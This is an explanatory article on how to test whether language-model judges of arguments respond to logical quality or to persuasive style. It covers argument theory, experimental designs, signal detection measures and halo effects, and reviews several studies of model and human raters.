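# Persuasiveness versus logical validity when language models judge arguments

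## What separates a persuasive argument from a sound one?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they are given. Researchers and companies now use them to grade essays, decide debates and score the answers of other models, largely because human raters are slow and expensive. A language model that scores, compares, or accepts and rejects texts in this way is called a model judge. Its users usually want it to assess the reasoning. But a writer can make a text sound more confident, cite more authorities, run longer, read more smoothly or stir more feeling without changing the reasoning. These features of wording and presentation are called style cues, and a judge of reasoning that responds to them will favour writers who sound right even if their reasoning is poor.

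Since antiquity, theorists have distinguished logic, the study of whether an argument justifies its conclusion, from rhetoric, the study of whether it persuades an audience.

### Validity, soundness and their limits

In logic, an argument consists of premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*. An example is "Shop sales rose on streets with the new bus and not on comparable streets without it, so the bus probably raised sales." The two statements about sales are the premises, the claim about the bus is the conclusion, and "so" marks the inference.

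An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The premises are absurd, but if they were true the conclusion would have to be true too, so the argument is valid. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are true, so its conclusion is always true. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion by luck, so a judge can't tell whether the reasoning is good just from knowing that the conclusion is true.

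The bus argument is not valid, because sales on those streets might have risen because a cinema opened nearby. Without the comparison, the argument would be "Shop sales rose on streets with the new bus, so the bus probably raised sales." Both versions fail a strict test of validity, although the one with the comparison streets clearly gives a better reason for its conclusion.

Most everyday arguments are in the same position. They are defeasible, meaning that they can support a conclusion which some further fact would overturn. For this reason Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, a survey of theories of argument and of attempts to automate their assessment, put cogency in the place of soundness. Cogency, or logical quality, has three parts:

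- Acceptability: it is rational to believe the premises. This stands in for truth, which is often impossible to establish.
- Relevance: the premises count for or against the conclusion.
- Sufficiency: the premises together give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion.

Unlike validity, relevance, acceptability, and sufficiency come in degrees. The philosophers Johnson and Blair introduced these three criteria in a 1970s textbook. Many teachers and theorists adopted them, but others criticized each one. Some thirty years later, Blair argued in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that they still have a place in evaluating arguments, though in much-modified roles.

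Some logicians still prefer to judge everyday arguments by validity. Their approach, natural language deductivism, treats an everyday argument as having an unstated premise of the form "if these premises hold, so does the conclusion". Both bus arguments then become valid, but they differ in how believable the extra premise is. "If sales rose on the bus streets and not on comparable ones, the bus probably raised them" is fairly easy to believe, while "If sales rose on the bus streets, the bus probably raised them" is much harder to believe. Critics find this reconstruction artificial. The dispute makes little difference to rating arguments, because on either account somebody has to decide how well the evidence about sales supports the claim about the bus.

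### Fallacies and persuasion

A fallacy is an argument whose premises do not support its conclusion in the way it suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from a similar working definition, an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". One of its examples is the claim that unemployment fell in the fourth quarter because the government had abolished the gasoline tax in the second. The fall did come after the tax was abolished, but new machinery or foreign demand might explain it equally well. The bus argument has the same weakness without its comparison streets, because a rise in trade across the whole town would produce the same sales figures.

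In *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments*, the philosopher Walton traces the appeal of several fallacies to mental shortcuts. One is to accept a statement as true when there is no reason to think it false. Another is to defer to expert opinion, which can be good or bad evidence depending on the case. Some theorists make deceptive appearance part of the definition of a fallacy, but Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, who treat fallacies as breaches of the rules for a reasonable discussion, leave it out as too subjective. A judge also cannot recognize a fallacy by its form alone. Attacking an opponent's character is usually a diversion, but pointing out that a speaker stands to gain from a policy may be a fair reason to doubt the speaker's claims about it.

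Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves an audience, or is expected to move it, towards its conclusion. It depends on the audience as well as the text, so the same argument can persuade some readers and not others. It also overlaps with logic. Aristotle counted reasoning as one of three means of persuasion, along with the speaker's credibility and the listeners' emotions.

### Three kinds of quality

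Wachsmuth and colleagues grouped the field's many criteria under three headings. Logical quality is cogency, and rhetorical quality is effectiveness in persuading the intended audience. Dialectical quality is what an argument contributes to settling a disagreement, including its answers to objections the author could have foreseen. The three headings, the eleven narrower dimensions under them, and a score for overall quality make fifteen dimensions in total.

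| Kind of quality | Dimension | What a rater asks |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Acceptability | Is it rational to believe the premises? |
| | Relevance | Do they bear on the conclusion? |
| | Sufficiency | Do they give enough support to draw it? |
| Rhetorical | Credibility | Does the author come across as worthy of belief? |
| | Emotional appeal | Does the text create feelings that open the audience to the argument? |
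| | Clarity | Is the language correct, unambiguous and to the point? |
| | Appropriateness | Do tone and word choice suit the issue? |
| | Arrangement | Do the issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order? |
| Dialectical | Global acceptability | Would the audience accept these arguments, and the way the author states them, as fit for the issue? |
| | Global relevance | Do they help people reach a conclusion on the issue? |
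| | Global sufficiency | Do they answer the objections one would expect? |

These criteria can overlap. In the bus argument, the comparison streets help make the evidence sufficient and also answer the obvious objection that sales might have risen everywhere.

Rhetorical quality is a merit. Clear writing makes the reasoning easier to check, because readers can't assess premises they can't find, and an ambiguous term can hide a gap in the logic. Emotion also has a legitimate place in moral and political debate. A teacher can fairly mark an essay partly on style, as long as those marks are kept separate from the marks for reasoning. But raters make a mistake if they are asked to judge how well the premises support the conclusion and give credit for the prose instead.

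Keeping the columns apart is hard even for specialists. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score short texts from online debate sites on every dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). On the 304 texts that all three considered to be arguments, cogency and effectiveness correlated at .81, where 1 would mean that the two scores rose and fell in perfect step. The researchers saw the correlations as largely matching theory, on which cogent arguments should tend to persuade. But the same expert gave both scores to the same text, and a general impression of the text could have pushed both in one direction. The score for effectiveness was also an expert's estimate, since nobody measured whether an audience changed its mind. The correlation cannot settle which explanation is right. (The much weaker link between emotional appeal and effectiveness, .31, means less than it might seem to, because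 235 of the 304 texts got the middle score for emotional appeal.)

When the cogent arguments in a collection are mostly also the effective ones, a judge that considered only persuasiveness would give nearly the same scores as one that considered only logic, and their total scores would not show which was which.

### How a model judge works

In pointwise judging, the prompt, or written instruction, gives the model one text to score. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) used this method on the same collection of debate texts in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* One of their prompts stated an issue ("Is TV better than books?"), the author's side, the author's argument and a definition of clarity, then asked the model to rate the clarity as high, medium or low, or to reply that it could not judge. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each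 time, the researchers ran each version at least three times. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, mostly gave medium ratings when the prompt contained the experts' definitions, and gave high ratings more often when it contained definitions simplified for students. A rating of "2 out of 3" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how other texts were rated under the same prompt.

Pairwise judging presents two texts and asks for the better one. In Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, the prompt labels two arguments on one topic A and B, names a single kind of quality, and permits only the answers "A", "B" and "Tie". To turn thousands of such answers into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that assigns each argument *i* a positive strength γᵢ and sets the chance that it beats argument *j* at

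P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three out of four comparisons, and the computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the recorded answers. Choosing between two texts is easier than placing one on a scale, and it avoids assuming that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high. With either method, though, the verdict may be a single digit or letter. Researchers can measure how often it matches a human verdict, but a match does not show whether the evidence or the wording produced the verdict.

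### One argument in four versions

One can vary an argument's reasoning and wording separately to see what a judge is responding to. The bus argument, for example, can be written with or without its comparison streets, and each version can be worded plainly or in a polished, confident way that adds no evidence.

| | Plain wording | Polished, confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| With comparison streets | "Shop sales rose on streets with the new bus and not on comparable streets without it, so the bus probably raised sales." | "Let there be no doubt about what happened. Where the new bus runs, shop sales rose; on comparable streets without it, they did not. The lesson is plain: the bus probably raised sales." |
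| Without comparison streets | "Shop sales rose on streets with the new bus, so the bus probably raised sales." | "Let there be no doubt about what happened. Where the new bus runs, shop sales rose. The lesson is plain: the bus probably raised sales." |

All four versions say "probably" so that polishing doesn't strengthen the claim. If the polished versions concluded that the bus *certainly* raised sales, the same evidence would support that conclusion less well, and a judge of logical quality would be right to mark them down.

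An ideal judge of logical quality rates both versions with the comparison streets above both versions without them, and ignores whether the wording is plain or polished. Scoring the texts one at a time on the three-point scale, it might give the first two a 2 and the other two a 1. The arguments with the comparison might not deserve a 3, because the city may have sent the bus down streets where trade was already picking up, and then the other streets would not be truly comparable. The arguments without the comparison still offer relevant evidence, since a fall in sales where the bus runs would have counted against the conclusion, but a rise alone isn't enough. In pairwise judging, the four texts make six pairs. The ideal judge answers "Tie" in the two pairs that differ only in wording and picks the argument with the comparison streets in the other four.

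The correct ranking of arguments by persuasiveness depends on the audience. For many audiences, the polished argument with the comparison would probably come first and the plain one without it last. The order of the other two is harder to guess. People at a public meeting might well prefer the confident argument that never mentions the comparison streets, while statisticians would ask about those streets at once and might find the confident phrasing irritating in both polished versions.

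The hardest pair for a model judge is the plain argument with the comparison against the polished argument without it, because the evidence favors one and the wording favors the other. If a model instructed to assess logical quality still prefers the polished argument, it has given wording more weight than evidence. A milder sensitivity to style would not show up in this pair, because the better evidence could still outweigh it. It would show up in the pairs with identical reasoning, where the model would consistently prefer the polished version even though the right answer is a tie.

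## How can an experiment tell style from soundness?

Careful writers often reason better, so a model judge's ratings of existing essays would prove little about the effect of style. The easiest study would measure how polished each essay is and check whether the judge rates the polished ones higher. It probably would, but better reasoning could explain the difference.

Natural text can also hide a real effect of style. Suppose that authors with weak results write more boldly to compensate. A judge that rewarded boldness might then show no correlation between boldness and ratings, because the higher marks for style would cancel the lower marks for results. Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing only essays that experts scored equally for logical quality. But expert scores are rough, and any difference in reasoning that the experts missed would still look like an effect of style.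 It is safer to vary the style on purpose and keep the reasoning the same.

### The two-by-two design

The four versions of the bus argument form a two-by-two design, which crosses reasoning with wording. Two versions that differ only in wording, or only in reasoning, form a minimal pair. Suppose that a judge rates many such sets of four from 1 to 10, with these invented averages:

| | Plain wording | Polished wording |
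|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Bad reasoning | 4.0 | 5.4 |

Three differences between the averages describe the judge:

- The style effect is the mean for polished texts minus the mean for plain ones: (7.6 + 5.4)/2 − (7.0 + 4.0)/2 = 1.0.
- The quality effect is the mean for good reasoning minus the mean for bad: (7.0 + 7.6)/2 − (4.0 + 5.4)/2 = 2.6.
- The interaction is what polish adds to good arguments minus what it adds to bad ones: (7.6 − 7.0) − (5.4 − 4.0) = −0.8.

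An ideal judge of logical quality would have a large quality effect, and its style effect and interaction would both be zero. The negative interaction here means that polish helps bad arguments more than good ones, so the gap between them shrinks from 3.0 points in plain wording to 2.2 in polished wording. A style effect of zero is not enough by itself, because if polish raised the score of every bad argument by a point and lowered the score of every good one by a point, the style effect would be zero but style would still strongly influence the judge's scores.

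A judge may also show no style effect because it hardly reacts to anything. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on research ideas from 600 machine learning conference papers. A language model wrote fifteen versions of each idea. Some changed only the style, for instance by making it wordier or more confident, while others removed the substance, added a logical flaw or enriched the content. OpenReviewer, a judge model built for scientific reviewing, had a style sensitivity close to zero when it also received background literature from the idea's field. But it never scored the stronger version of an idea above the weaker one, apparently because it gave nearly everything the same score.

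The same experiment included the hardest pairing from the bus example, a good idea in plain wording against a poor one in persuasive wording. On average, four general-purpose judges scored the good idea higher in about 55% of these pairs. The measure counts a tie as a failure, so the other 45% may include ties as well as pairs where the judges preferred the poor idea.

### Discrimination and the bar for acceptance

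Many judges give a verdict (accept or reject, correct or incorrect) instead of a rating. A judge that accepts more bad arguments when they are polished may have become worse at telling good from bad, or it may have become more likely to accept any argument, good or bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two effects.

In signal detection theory, the judge assigns each argument a strength and accepts the argument if its strength is above a threshold. Good arguments get higher strengths on average, but the bell curves for good and bad arguments overlap. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

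One can calculate both from two rates. The correct rejection rate is the share of bad arguments that the judge rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of good arguments that it rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d' = z(correct rejection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = ½ [z(correct rejection rate) + z(false rejection rate)].

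The formulas work because z(correct rejection rate) is how far the bar lies above the centre of the bad arguments, and z(false rejection rate) is how far it lies above the centre of the good ones. The second value is usually negative, since the bar is normally below that centre. Subtracting the second from the first gives the distance between the centres, and averaging them gives the bar's position relative to the midpoint.

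Suppose a judge sees 100 good and 100 bad arguments in both plain and polished wording. It accepts 80 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones in plain wording, and 90 of the good ones and 45 of the bad ones in polished wording.

| | Good accepted | Bad accepted | z(correct rejection) | z(false rejection) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 30 | z(0.70) = 0.52 | z(0.20) = −0.84 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
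| Polished | 90 | 45 | z(0.55) = 0.13 | z(0.10) = −1.28 | 1.41 | −0.58 |

Discriminability hardly changes. With samples of this size, chance alone would typically move each d' by about 0.2, so a difference of 0.04 is well within noise. The fall of 0.42 in c is roughly three times its standard error. Polish has made the judge more willing to accept arguments, and it now accepts 50% more bad ones. Overall accuracy falls only from 75% to 72.5%, because the extra good arguments that the judge accepts offset most of the extra bad ones.

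The interaction calculated from acceptance rates would have had the wrong sign. It is (90 − 80) − (45 − 30) = −5 percentage points, which suggests a small loss of discrimination, although d' rose slightly. This happens because acceptance rates cannot exceed 100%. If a judge with the same d' of 1.37 became lenient enough to accept 95% of good arguments, it would accept 61% of bad ones. The gap between the two rates would shrink from 50 points to 34, even though the judge could tell good arguments from bad ones as well as before.

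Psychologists disputed this point in research on syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They used a two-by-two design that varies both validity and how believable the conclusion is. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid syllogisms when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid ones and 8% of the invalid ones. The interaction is (92 − 92) − (46 − 8) = −38 points. For about three decades, most researchers took such figures as evidence that people reason better about conclusions they find unbelievable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 experiments with 993 participants using signal detection models. It found no general effect of believability on how well people told valid syllogisms from invalid ones,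 although there were signs of an effect that depended on a person's reasoning ability.

Presentation can affect either d' or c. In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) gave 76 students syllogisms in a clear font or in a small, pale, italic script. The students who read the script were worse at telling valid syllogisms from invalid ones, scoring 0.51 against 0.92 on a measure closely related to d'. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that plausible explanations lowered the bar for model judges, reducing c by about 0.4 on average without a clear change in d'.

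The formulas assume that the strengths of good arguments vary as much as those of bad ones. If the spreads differ, a shift of the bar can look like a change in d'. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues found the assumption acceptable for people judging syllogisms, but it may be wrong for language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer factual questions and measured strength by the probability each model gave to its own answer. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. This suggests that the assumption may also fail when models judge someone else's argument, but that is a different task, so the results can't be used to correct the formulas. Experimenters can check the assumption by asking the judge how confident it is in each verdict and using the answers to estimate the two spreads separately.

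If a judge accepts all 100 good arguments, its false rejection rate is zero and the corresponding z value is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies signal detection to models' refusals of unsafe requests, handles such cases with a log-linear correction. In its usual form, this correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total, so 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101.

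### Why a lower bar still matters in pairwise judging

Polish may make the judge more lenient, or it may make every polished argument seem stronger. Greater leniency would do no harm in pairwise judging, which has no bar for acceptance, but a change in apparent strength could. Acceptance rates would be the same in both cases, and the criterion can't distinguish them because it gives only the position of the bar relative to the arguments' strengths. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, a study of human perception, describes the same ambiguity and concludes that nobody can resolve it without a direct measure of the observer's internal state.

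Suppose that polish does make arguments seem stronger. If the bar stands at zero, the acceptance rates in the worked case imply average strengths of 0.84 for good plain arguments, −0.52 for bad plain ones, 1.28 for good polished ones and −0.13 for bad polished ones. Under the same assumptions of normal curves and equal spread, the chance that an argument with average strength μ₁ beats one with average strength μ₂ is

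P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √2),

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The √2 is there because both strengths vary, which makes their difference vary more than either one alone.

| Pair | Difference in average strength | Chance that the good argument wins |
|---|---|---|
| Good plain against bad plain | 1.37 | 83% |
| Good polished against bad polished | 1.41 | 84% |
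| Good plain against bad polished | 0.97 | 75% |
| Good polished against bad plain | 1.81 | 90% |

The judge picks the good argument about 83% of the time when both arguments are plain, 75% when only the bad one is polished, and 90% when only the good one is. The average of 75% and 90% is about 83%, so if good and bad arguments were polished equally often, the judge's overall accuracy would barely change. Accuracy falls when the side with the worse case has the better writer, or puts more effort into the writing because its case is worse.

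If polish had only made the judge more lenient, the good plain argument should still have won about 83% of the time. An experimenter therefore has to pair plain arguments with polished ones to find out which explanation is right.

### What can go wrong with the texts

All these calculations assume that the rewriting changed only the wording, which is hard to achieve. To make the weaker bus argument sound authoritative, someone might write that sales rose "precisely where the new bus runs". This implies that sales did not rise elsewhere, so it adds the missing comparison even though it sounds like mere emphasis. "A sustained rise in sales" would also add evidence. A judge would be right to score these versions higher.

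Even a few such accidents can make the judge look worse than it is. If polishing repaired one in ten of the bad arguments in the worked case, the judge would accept about 50 of them instead of 45, and d' in polished wording would appear to fall from 1.41 to 1.29, even though the judge had made no new mistakes.

The usual check is to ask people who haven't seen the judge's ratings whether the two versions have the same premises, the same conclusion and the same link between them. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, did this for fallacious arguments that language models had rewritten in emotional language. The rewrites kept the original reasoning in 89% of cases. One of the four rewriting strategies, which replaced ordinary words with vivid ones, disrupted the reasoning so often that the researchers dropped it.

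Ji and colleagues had two annotators check a sample of their rewrites and found the substance intact in about 93%. The rate was 97.5% for simple paraphrases but 87.5% for versions that combined a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical value. Because the rewrites with the strongest style were also the most likely to have changed the content, a larger effect for them could be partly due to those changes. An experimenter can remove the pairs that failed the check and see whether the effect remains.

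Length tends to change along with tone. The polished bus argument with the comparison streets has 33 words and the plain one has 22, so a judge that prefers the polished version may just prefer longer texts. Experimenters can set a word limit for both versions, or add a third version padded with neutral words to the length of the polished one. If the padded version gains as much as the polished one, length explains the result. They can also check whether the effect grows with the number of added words. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, human readers had more trouble spotting fallacies in the emotional versions, but they did worst with the strategy that added the fewest words, so length was probably not the cause.

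A judge comparing two texts may favour whichever comes first. An experiment can control for this by running each pair in both orders, then either counting a preference only if the same text wins twice or averaging the two results. The order of the answer options can also bias pointwise judging, so Cai and colleagues shuffled the possible verdicts.

Language models now write most of the texts for such experiments, because paying people to rewrite thousands of arguments is expensive. If a person wrote the original and a model wrote the polished version, a judge that prefers model prose will appear to prefer polish. Ji and colleagues therefore had the model that wrote the styled versions also paraphrase each idea in no particular style, and compared the styled versions with this paraphrase instead of the original. Their index of style bias averages the absolute differences in scores, so random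 variation also raises it. A paraphrase also cannot rule out that the model's idea of "confident" is unusual. Checking that requires texts from a second model, or at least some written by people.

Some of the "good" and "bad" labels may also be wrong. If one label in ten were wrong in each group of the worked case, the measured d' would fall from 1.37 to about 1.06 in plain wording and from 1.41 to about 1.07 in polished wording. The judge would look worse than it is. Label errors concentrated in one wording would also create an apparent style effect, but errors that affect both wordings equally would not.

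Experimenters can reduce the uncertainty by weakening an argument themselves, for example by deleting the comparison streets from the bus argument. They then know which version is weaker, even if experts would disagree about how good either one is. When they use existing material, they can discard doubtful items. They also need good arguments to compare with the bad ones. Chen and colleagues used a set of only fallacious arguments, which cannot show whether readers who miss more fallacies have become less discerning or just more generous. Experimenters can distinguish the two by using matched pairs of valid and fallacious arguments.

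### Measuring rhetoric with the research held fixed

Researchers can also use deliberate rewriting to measure the style of texts that people wrote for their own purposes. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) studied how strongly machine learning researchers promote their work in papers. They compared how boldly researchers wrote a paper with how boldly others might have written up the same research. Counting bold words wouldn't be enough, because researchers with striking results have reason to use them.

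They took 8,485 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A language model extracted the methods, experiments and results from each paper and left out the surrounding narrative. Models then wrote new abstracts from this material in the style of 30 personas, including a sleep-deprived PhD student, an overly cautious statistician and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. Each new abstract had to be within 15 words of the original's length.

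The researchers next placed the personas on a scale. For each pair of personas, they sampled 20 papers and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which persona's abstract overclaimed more. They fed the 8,700 verdicts into the Bradley-Terry model and took the logarithm of each persona's strength as its rhetorical score. The judge then compared every original abstract with the 30 persona abstracts for the same paper, which gave 254,550 more verdicts and a score for each paper. An abstract that won or lost all 30 comparisons would have had an infinite score, so the researchers added a statistical assumption that pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

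Rhetorical scores had almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings of the papers (−0.015), but they were associated with later attention. Among papers with the same average rating, year and subfield, one extra unit of rhetorical score was associated with about 24.5 more citations and about three more mentions in news outlets and blogs. For comparison, one extra point in the average rating was associated with about 89 more citations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reviewers read the whole paper, while a wider audience often reads only the abstract.

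Average rhetorical scores declined slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rise largely to authors' use of language models. They sorted 2,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by rhetorical score and estimated the share of model-written text in each. The estimated share was 9.0% in the least rhetorical group and 20.9% in the most rhetorical. The same method gave a share below 1% even for the boldest papers from 2017 to 2023, which is good evidence that it doesn't just misclassify bold prose as model-written. The evidence that language models caused the boldness is weaker, because authors who like bold claims may also be readier to use the models.

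To validate the judge, Qiu and colleagues recruited 42 people with computer science degrees and gave them the same task. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's in 88.4% of 69 comparisons, and scores calculated from the human verdicts correlated at .92 with scores calculated from GPT-4o's. The choice of personas made little difference to the scores. When the researchers repeatedly split the 30 personas at random into two halves and scored all the papers with each half, the two sets correlated at .89 on average. In a simpler method, a model read the abstract alongside the methods and results and rated overclaiming from 1 to 10. Its ratings were mostly 2s and 3s and did not predict attention consistently.

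These checks show that the judge recognizes bold writing much as people do, but not that the abstracts for one paper differ only in style. Several personas had instructions to emphasize limitations, and another to concentrate on technical details, so their abstracts probably report different facts from the same results section. An abstract that leaves out a serious limitation is bolder, but it also gives the reader less of the evidence. The scores therefore reflect both wording and the choice of facts, which is reasonable for a study of hype but unsuitable for testing whether a judge responds to wording alone.

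A further weakness of the finding about reviewers is that it compares different papers by different authors. The rhetorical score measures how boldly an abstract presents a paper's results, correcting only for what those results are. If researchers with weaker papers write bolder abstracts, reviewers could be giving some credit for boldness without any correlation between the score and their ratings. Ruling that out would require sending reviewers the same paper with different abstracts.

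## Can models rate logical and rhetorical quality separately?

A model judge asked for separate logic and rhetoric scores will give both, but both may reflect a single overall impression of the text. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a rater impressed by one quality of a person or text also rates the other qualities higher. A model judge with a strong halo effect might give the polished bus argument without the comparison streets high marks for clarity, credibility and sufficiency, even though polish does not make the evidence sufficient.

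### How to test for a halo

In the usual test, people and a model rate the same arguments for logic and for rhetoric, and researchers check whether the two scores correlate more strongly in the model's ratings than in the human ones. For example, experts' scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at .81 on the debate texts from Wachsmuth and colleagues, so a model with a correlation of .95 on those texts would seem to show a stronger halo effect than the experts.

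But it might just be more consistent. Random error in ratings pulls the correlation between them towards zero. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of logic scores × reliability of rhetoric scores),

where reliability is the correlation between two independent sets of ratings of the same quality. To take invented figures, say that human scores for logic and rhetoric correlate at .60 and each have a reliability of .70, while a model's scores correlate at .80 and each have a reliability of .98. Removing the effect of the error gives .60/.70 = .86 for the people and .80/.98 = .82 for the model. On these figures the model separates logic from rhetoric slightly better than the people do, although its raw correlation is much higher.

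The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, but a halo effect makes them rise and fall together. Researchers can avoid this with human raters by having one group rate logic and another rate rhetoric. Two runs of the same model are not independent, because both will probably produce the same overall impression.

### Early comparisons with human raters

Model ratings are far more repeatable than human ones. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rate short debate texts on all fifteen dimensions of the Wachsmuth taxonomy, with a separate prompt for each dimension. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha between repeated runs of the same prompt was .73 to .78 for GPT-3.5 and up to .99 for PaLM 2. It was .40 among the three experts, .37 among students without training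 in argumentation, and .25 for the two groups combined.

Because people agreed so little, the researchers compared the models with them only on texts that all three experts, or all three students, had scored the same. The experts were unanimous about cogency on 122 of 304 texts. PaLM 2 did best on appropriateness and global relevance, where its agreement with people reached .71. GPT-3.5 agreed with the experts on local and global sufficiency less often than chance would predict.

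Local sufficiency concerns the strength of the evidence, so this might mean that GPT-3.5 could judge an argument's manner better than its reasoning. It might also reflect how the model used the scale, because alpha falls when raters use different parts of it. If the experts had unanimously given low marks to most of the compared texts, GPT-3.5's tendency to give medium marks would count as systematic disagreement, even if the model could tell the weaker texts from the stronger ones.

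The researchers also suggested using models as additional raters, because adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' ratings raised alpha from .40 to .50. Adding only one lowered it to .37, so the rise with five probably came mostly from the PaLM 2 ratings agreeing with each other. They would also agree if they all shared the same halo effect.

Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, used audience votes instead of expert scores. They took 833 political debates from debate.org, a now-closed website where users voted on which side made the more convincing arguments. The models could answer "Pro", "Con" or "Tie", so guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority vote in 60.50% of debates, about as often as an individual voter agreed with the other voters (60.69%). Llama 2, an open model from Meta, matched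 the majority vote in only 24.91%.

GPT-4 was therefore about as good as a typical voter at predicting the vote, but the vote was about persuasion. A judge could predict it well by recognizing the better writer or guessing which side most users already favoured. Nobody asked the voters which side had reasoned better, so the result can't show whether GPT-4 would have answered that question differently.

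### Twelve models and three kinds of quality

Ocampo and colleagues asked about logic and rhetoric separately. They used an existing collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Crowdworkers had compared 13,952 pairs of these arguments and said which was better on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged the same pairs. The models had between 7 billion and 104 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and none was among the newest at the time.

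The researchers turned these verdicts into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ and sets the odds of argument *i* beating argument *j* at γᵢ to γⱼ. These odds multiply along a chain. If X beats Y two times in three and Y beats Z two times in three, the odds are 2 to 1 in each case, so X should beat Z with odds of 4 to 1 even if nobody compares them. The crowdworkers therefore needed to see only about a third of the possible pairs within each topic, and each argument appeared in 22 comparisons on average. Fitting the model means adjusting the strengths until every argument's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The basic formula does not allow for ties, so the researchers counted each tie as one win for each argument.

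Meta's Llama-70B gave the best results, using a "few-shot" prompt with three examples of human verdicts on the same topic. The first two columns of the table show how closely its rankings matched those from the crowdworkers' verdicts. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders, so a value of .33 means that about two pairs in three are in the same order.

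| Quality | Spearman | Kendall | Verdicts matching the crowdworker's | Matches from always answering "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | .479 | .329 | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Rhetorical | .488 | .333 | 52.8% | 45.6% |
| Dialectical | .464 | .318 | 53.0% | 46.8% |

Averaged over the three kinds of quality, the correlations were .477 (Spearman), .473 (Pearson, which uses the strengths themselves) and .327 (Kendall).

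The researchers also report a Cohen's kappa of .493, which they call moderate agreement. Kappa corrects for chance matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share one would expect if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Random guessing should score about zero, but in this paper it scores .286, and always answering "A" scores between .41 and .44. Applying the formula to the paper's own agreement rates and counts of verdicts gives a kappa of only about .19 for each kind of quality. Even that may be generous. The paper credits the strategy of always answering "A" with 48.3% of matches on logic, although the crowdworkers chose A in only 44.6% of the pairs. The correlations are a better guide to how well the model did, and they do show a real but modest relationship with human judgments.

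The near-identical rows could mean that Llama-70B judges logic and rhetoric equally well, or that it produces one overall ranking that matches both of the crowdworkers' rankings equally well because those are similar to each other. Comparing the model's logic ranking with the crowdworkers' *rhetoric* ranking could help distinguish these explanations. If that correlation were about .30, compared with .48 for the two logic rankings, the model would be picking up something specific to logic. If it were also .48, there would be no sign of separation, although the cause could be the crowdworkers' halo rather than the model's. Ocampo and colleagues don't report this correlation or those between the model's own rankings, but others could calculate them from the verdicts they released.

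The verdict counts give a partial answer. In the simplest prompt, the two questions differed only in the word "logically" or "rhetorically". Llama-70B chose argument B 5,175 times when asked about logic and 6,187 times when asked about rhetoric, so changing that word altered at least 7% of its verdicts. This shows that the model was sensitive to the question. But it also favored argument A, which came first, more strongly when asked about logic, so some of the changed verdicts could reflect a change in position bias rather than a judgment of the arguments' quality.

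Mistral-7B, one of the smallest models, was an extreme case. With the few-shot prompt, it chose B in 95% of pairs for logic and A in 85% for rhetoric, so it named opposite winners in at least 80% of pairs. Its rankings barely correlated with the crowdworkers' (average Spearman correlation of .08). It would still pass a halo test that checked only for low correlations between the two qualities, because a halo test is informative only if the judge has some skill at rating each quality.

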